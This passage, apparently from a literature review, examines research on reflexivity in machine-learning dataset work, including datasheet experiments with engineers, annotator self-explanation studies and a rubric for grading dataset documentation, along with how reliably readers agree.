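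*ProactBench* might have reconsidered who did the labeling. Its conversations are synthetic, and a language model, GPT-5.4, which the documentation calls a "neutral referee", marks each response as a pass, a partial pass or a fail. Readers can check individual decisions because the model has to quote its evidence and apply a rubric fixed one turn earlier. But Cambo and Gergle would say that a model's judgements always resemble some people's more than others', and the validator will accept the file even if no one has found out whose judgements GPT-5.4's resemble.

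## Trials of reflexive prompts and of grading by readers

A few researchers have tested prompts for reflection on engineers, academics and crowdworkers and recorded what the participants noticed or wrote. Others have graded finished documents to see how much readers agree about them.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

Karen Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether engineers notice more ethical problems in a dataset when it comes with a datasheet. (Karen Boyd, who published the experiment as a paper in 2021, is not the Boyd who developed QUINTA.)

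All 23 engineers were asked to imagine that a national chain of jewelry stores wanted software to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. They had to decide whether and how to use a collection of face photographs for it. They saw a sample of 171 photographs, chosen so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven engineers, picked at random, also received a datasheet. Everyone thought aloud for about 25 minutes while making a plan, then answered increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

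Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue before the interview began, compared with four of the 12 without one. By the end of the interview, everybody had raised an issue except one engineer, who had a datasheet but didn't read it. The difference between the groups is encouraging but small. If the datasheet had no effect, chance would give the datasheet group a lead at least this large about 15% of the time.

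The datasheet also included some of the answers. It described most people in the photographs as white and male, and disclosed that those pictured had not necessarily agreed to publication. Four of the seven engineers raised their first issue while reading it. This suggests that a datasheet can warn people who use a dataset. It is little evidence for or against Gebru and colleagues' other hope, that *writing* a datasheet makes creators examine their assumptions, because these engineers only read one.

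Noticing an ethical problem is also different from noticing one's own part in it. One engineer, who supported law enforcement "as a law abiding citizen", found the project morally acceptable. Another imagined police mistaking a customer's wallet for a gun. Both brought a view of the police to the task. The first engineer disclosed a position, but used it to support a conclusion rather than to question one.

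Karen Boyd asked the engineers what had made them notice an issue. They struggled to answer, even when she reworded the question, although they had noticed it less than an hour earlier. Researchers who write positionality statements have to explain how their background affected decisions they may have made a year ago, so readers should probably not expect very accurate explanations.

### Stating limitations and comparing interpretations

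In *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) developed guided activities to help machine-learning researchers recognise and describe the limitations of their work. Twenty machine-learning researchers each brought one of their own papers and looked for limitations in it as if they had not yet published it. Six specialists in neighbouring fields reviewed the activities, and another four machine-learning researchers tried a nearly final version and answered a survey.

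The study found early evidence that the activities may help researchers feel more prepared and more willing to discuss limitations. But it had no comparison group, the activities changed throughout, and the interviewer talked the first participants through them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the participants, who volunteered through social media, may have been unusually keen on such a tool. Researchers who feel willing to disclose a weakness may still leave it out when the deadline comes, particularly if reviewers penalise them for disclosing it.

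Smith and colleagues cite three ways that authors write about limitations. Some confess and ask reviewers for forgiveness, some mention a weakness only to dismiss it, and some discuss how it affects their findings. A follow-up study could give the activities to half of a group of authors and count how many in each half discuss the effect on their findings. This would still measure reflection more than reflexivity, because the toxic-comment team could discuss very well how an English-only archive limits its results without asking why that archive was its first choice.

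Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflexis*, built software for teams of researchers who interpret interviews and similar material. It prompts them to reflect while they label passages, rather than afterwards, and keeps a history of how they create, split and merge their categories. When two researchers interpret a passage differently, it shows the difference alongside what each has written about their own position.

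Twelve qualitative researchers tried it in six pairs. Ye and colleagues report that it encouraged more detailed reflection and helped the pairs treat disagreements as worth discussing. The participants also wanted notes that connected larger ideas and more control over when alerts appeared. These findings describe how the work felt and proceeded, but don't show whether the pairs reached better interpretations.

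Asking researchers whether they are reflexive would not have shown much either. In a survey that Ye and colleagues ran before building the software, 40 of 55 researchers said they often or always considered how their experience shaped their interpretations. The history of categories is more promising evidence, because an outsider could look up when a category changed and what the researchers wrote at the time.

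### Annotators who explain their own labels

Two studies from 2026 used prompts that are closer to full reflexivity, because they asked annotators how their own position affected a particular judgement. Annotators rarely get to explain themselves.

Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked 30 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for luxury skincare. The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability and how these had affected their lives. They then rated each text, highlighted the passages that mattered, tagged those passages with parts of their identity and explained the connection. Five of the workers later gave interviews.

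Some of the answers contain information that a demographic form would miss. One Black woman connected the job advertisement with her gender but the skincare advertisement with her ethnicity. Another participant first rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent non-native speakers. The toxic-comment team would hope for this kind of second thought. However, the task also made her reread the text closely, and that alone might have changed her mind. There was no comparison group that reread the text without thinking about identity.

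Other answers were thin. One worker's whole explanation was the single word "Women". Another criticised the skincare text for excluding people on low incomes but tagged the passage with her gender. Arzberger and colleagues interpret the minimal answers as a choice not to invest more effort or emotion, which is plausible for a personal task at £9 an hour. Some workers may just have been in a hurry. The task also made one interviewee feel guilty about the advantages of being white, and it brought up childhood memories of assimilation that upset another.

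Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, included a comparison group. Their 104 crowdworkers each labeled ten deliberately ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." Before labeling, 60 of them read about a local dispute and had a short conversation with a chatbot about their own experiences. The chatbot turned the conversation into a first-person account, which they could consult while they worked. The other 44 began labeling immediately. Both groups explained each label in at least 50 words and were invited to mention their identity or experience if it had affected their reading.

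| Measure | With the conversation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| How relevant their identity or experience felt (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| How harmful the posts seemed (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Spread of labels per post (entropy, in bits) | 2.05 | 1.88 |
| Explanations that drew on the annotator's own situation | 50.8% | 20.8% |
| Explanations that relied only on the literal wording | 12.5% | 40.8% |
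| Final reflections that cited the annotator's own position | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The last three rows come from a closer analysis of 24 participants. Entropy is 0 if everyone gives a post the same label, and about 2.32 if they split evenly among the five labels.

The conversation clearly changed what people wrote, since explanations based on their own situation more than doubled. This category is fairly broad, though, and includes recognising a familiar kind of rhetoric as well as personal episodes and group membership.

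The change in the labels is harder to explain. People who had the conversation rated the posts as more harmful, either because they noticed something they would otherwise have missed or because they guessed what the researchers wanted. Munir and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and offer the wider spread of labels as their main evidence against the second. This is some evidence, but the labels would also spread out if only some participants tried to please the researchers. Another measure of agreement fell for posts on religion and gender but rose slightly for posts on immigration, the topic with the most participants.

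Whether more disagreement is good depends on what the labels are for. A company that wants annotators to apply its definition consistently would consider the conversation a failure, but Munir and colleagues consider it a success because they think that ambiguous posts have several legitimate readings and that a dataset should preserve them.

The chatbot may also have influenced how the annotators saw themselves. The researchers compared 12 first-person accounts with the conversations behind them and found that five contained at least one statement the conversation did not support. An annotator who consulted one of these five accounts was reasoning partly from the chatbot's description of her life.

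### When people give a method instead

At the end of the study, participants from both groups saw how other people had labeled the same posts. They then had to write at least 80 words about what in their background had shaped their different reading. Of the 24 participants analyzed more closely, 13 cited their own position and six instead described a general method of reading. One claimed to agree with the other labelers, one restated a view without explaining it, and one declined to connect the reading with a personal position. The published categories do not account for the remaining two.

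Even a direct question with a minimum answer length did not produce a positional answer from everyone. Eight of the 12 people who had talked to the chatbot gave one, compared with five of the 12 in the other group, and with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. The question was also worded as if background had made the difference, so some of the 13 may have supplied a background because the question required one.

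The six who gave a method weren't necessarily avoiding the question. An annotator who judges posts by their literal wording can honestly say so, but that answer is incomplete because it leaves out where they learned to read that way. The three computer scientists might give the same answer, and a reflexive version would add that their training rewards definitions they can apply to a text without knowing who wrote it.

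The participant who declined, an immigrant, attributed the readings to education rather than immigration status. Munir and colleagues take this as a sign that people's accounts of their position do not always match how it influences them. That may be so, but education is also part of a person's position, and the participant may have been right about which part mattered. A researcher who expects the answer to be immigration can easily mistake a different answer for a lack of reflexivity.

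### A rubric for 25 datasets

Even if prompts lead people to write more about themselves, someone still has to judge what they write. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) presents a rubric with 19 dimensions and applies it to 25 datasets published at NeurIPS. Raters decide whether the documentation passes a minimum standard, and whether it meets a higher standard fully, partly or not at all.

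The criteria include reflexivity. Under "context awareness", dataset creators should consider how their perspectives, their field and their social, political and historical context keep the data from being a neutral picture of the world. Another dimension covers how their expertise and working practices shaped the dataset.

The raters were members of the research team with varying experience of machine learning and data curation. They practised on five datasets, then graded 20 more in three rounds of ten, five and five. After each round the team improved the rubric and its guidance, which includes a glossary and sample evaluations.

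Agreement between raters improved over time. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured it with an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected from random marking. The values for individual datasets ranged from 0.45 to 0.89, and all five in the last round were at least 0.76. Raters disagreed on 32% of ratings in training, then 25%, 23% and finally 7%.

The final figures probably overstate how much the raters would agree independently, because in the last set of evaluations they read one another's comments and updated their marks. Bhardwaj and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether the rubric got better or the raters got used to it. A new reviewer would benefit only from improvements to the rubric.

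Their statistic describes the reliability of the raters' average mark, which is higher than that of any one rater. The examples in the paper show three raters. For three raters, if R is the published value, the value for a single rater is:

r = R / (3 − 2R)

An R of 0.45 therefore corresponds to about 0.21 for one rater, and 0.89 to about 0.73. The statistic also does not account for differences in strictness. Two raters count as perfectly consistent even if one always marks a step lower than the other, although that difference could decide whether a team's dataset gets the mark it needs.

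Some disagreements came from words that the two fields use differently, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call "false friends". In computing, a reliable system performs consistently, while in data curation, reliable data can stand for the facts they record. One rater gave no credit to a dataset's plans for keeping its data reliable when other people reuse them, another gave partial credit, and a third gave full credit, pointing to a permanent identifier and a maintenance plan. A glossary can help with such differences in meaning.

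It can help less when raters understand the words but expect different things. Two raters failed a dataset because its creators had not explained what expertise they used to build it. A third passed it because the documentation described the kind of work as specialised. They were grading one of the dimensions closest to reflexivity, and they disagreed about whether dataset creators can describe their field instead of themselves.

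The overall figures combine these dimensions with more factual ones, such as whether people can find and access the data. High agreement on access could therefore hide much lower agreement on whether the creators had examined their own perspective.

### A formula for the rubric, a different verdict from each reader

The toxic-comment team could try to satisfy "context awareness" like this:

> Our dataset is not a neutral representation of online conversation. Our perspectives, our field and our social, political and historical context all shaped it.

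This statement covers nearly everything the criterion mentions, and it is true of every dataset. A strict rater would not give it full marks, but then the mark would depend on the rater's strictness as well as the rubric. Conference organisers could tighten the rubric by requiring an example, but authors would learn to supply one. They could also require authors to describe a decision that changed, but this would penalise teams that rightly changed nothing.

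Formulaic writing is also hard to spot in a single document. Munir and colleagues examined the explanations of 12 participants after the chatbot conversation, and two participants had ended all ten of theirs with the same sentence. Anyone who read all ten would notice the repetition, but a reader who saw only one might find it thoughtful, and reviewers usually see only one statement from each team.

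In the same study, two coders working independently agreed closely on a narrower question, whether each explanation drew on the annotator's own situation (kappa = 0.84). But they were judging only the reason the annotator offered. A reader can't tell from the explanation whether that was the real reason or one the annotator thought of after choosing the label.

Some qualitative researchers would rather not score such accounts. McDonald and Seberger call for "generative reflexivity", in which authors explain how they reached their understanding, and would not rely on "pseudo-quantitative coding practices". On this view, the toxic-comment team should show readers the pilot round, the comments on which dialect speakers disagreed with it, and the old and new definitions. Readers could then follow the reasoning and object at any point, and the account would be much harder to fake in a few minutes.

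A detailed account can still be selective, and readers differ over how much detail is enough. Crabtree (2024) reports in *H is for Human and How (Not) To Evaluate Qualitative Research* that peer reviewers liked an early version of the paper and asked for minor changes, but a sceptical associate editor demanded significant ones. Crabtree blames the habit of judging qualitative work by numbers, such as how many people a researcher interviewed. This is only Crabtree's side of the story, but on either side's account the paper's fate depended heavily on who read it.

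Crabtree proposes that reviewers replace such numbers with five criteria, including methodological reflexivity and whether the findings are useful to the field. Reviewers would then at least be looking for the same things, though they could still disagree about whether a study met the criteria.

Authors currently have reasons to satisfy both interpretive researchers and those who expect measures of reliability. McDonald and Seberger analysed a set of papers that all cite the same article on inter-rater reliability, and found that the papers repeatedly combined interpretive commitments with expectations about coding, agreement and validation. An author might say that interpretation depends on the researcher and then report how closely two researchers agreed. These practices can be consistent, since low agreement can show a team where to look more closely. But the analysis examined how authors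 present their rigour, not whether reviewers would agree about which accounts are good.

Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest another approach, in which evaluators give dataset creators questions and recommendations instead of marks, and treat disagreement as a reason to talk. This would suit a team that is still building its dataset, but would be less useful to a conference that has to accept or reject a thousand papers by a fixed date.

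### Outcomes that nobody measured

In 2026, Alejandro called for researchers to study reflexivity empirically, as something people do under certain conditions and with certain effects. An evaluation should check whether people carried out the exercise properly and whether it improved the research. Alejandro suggests, among other methods, comparing research decisions or interpretations before and after a reflexive exercise.

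A before-and-after comparison is a good start, but people often improve their work simply by returning to it. A comparison group that revised for the same number of hours without reflexive prompts would show how much of the improvement came from the prompts.

The trials described here measured what people noticed, wrote, felt or chose as a label, usually within a single session. None followed a team to see whether it built a different dataset, or tested whether a classifier trained on that dataset made fewer mistakes about the people its creators had overlooked. None checked whether participants approached their next project differently, which Alejandro would count as the deepest kind of change. The engineers in Karen Boyd's study planned how they would use a dataset but did not build the system, so nobody knows whether noticing a problem would have led them to fix it.

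The trials also did not test whether readers can tell an honest reflexive account from an invented one. Researchers could test this by observing several teams at work, then asking strangers to grade the teams' accounts mixed with accounts by fluent writers who had examined nothing. If the strangers graded the invented accounts just as highly, a conference would have little reason to grade reflexive accounts.
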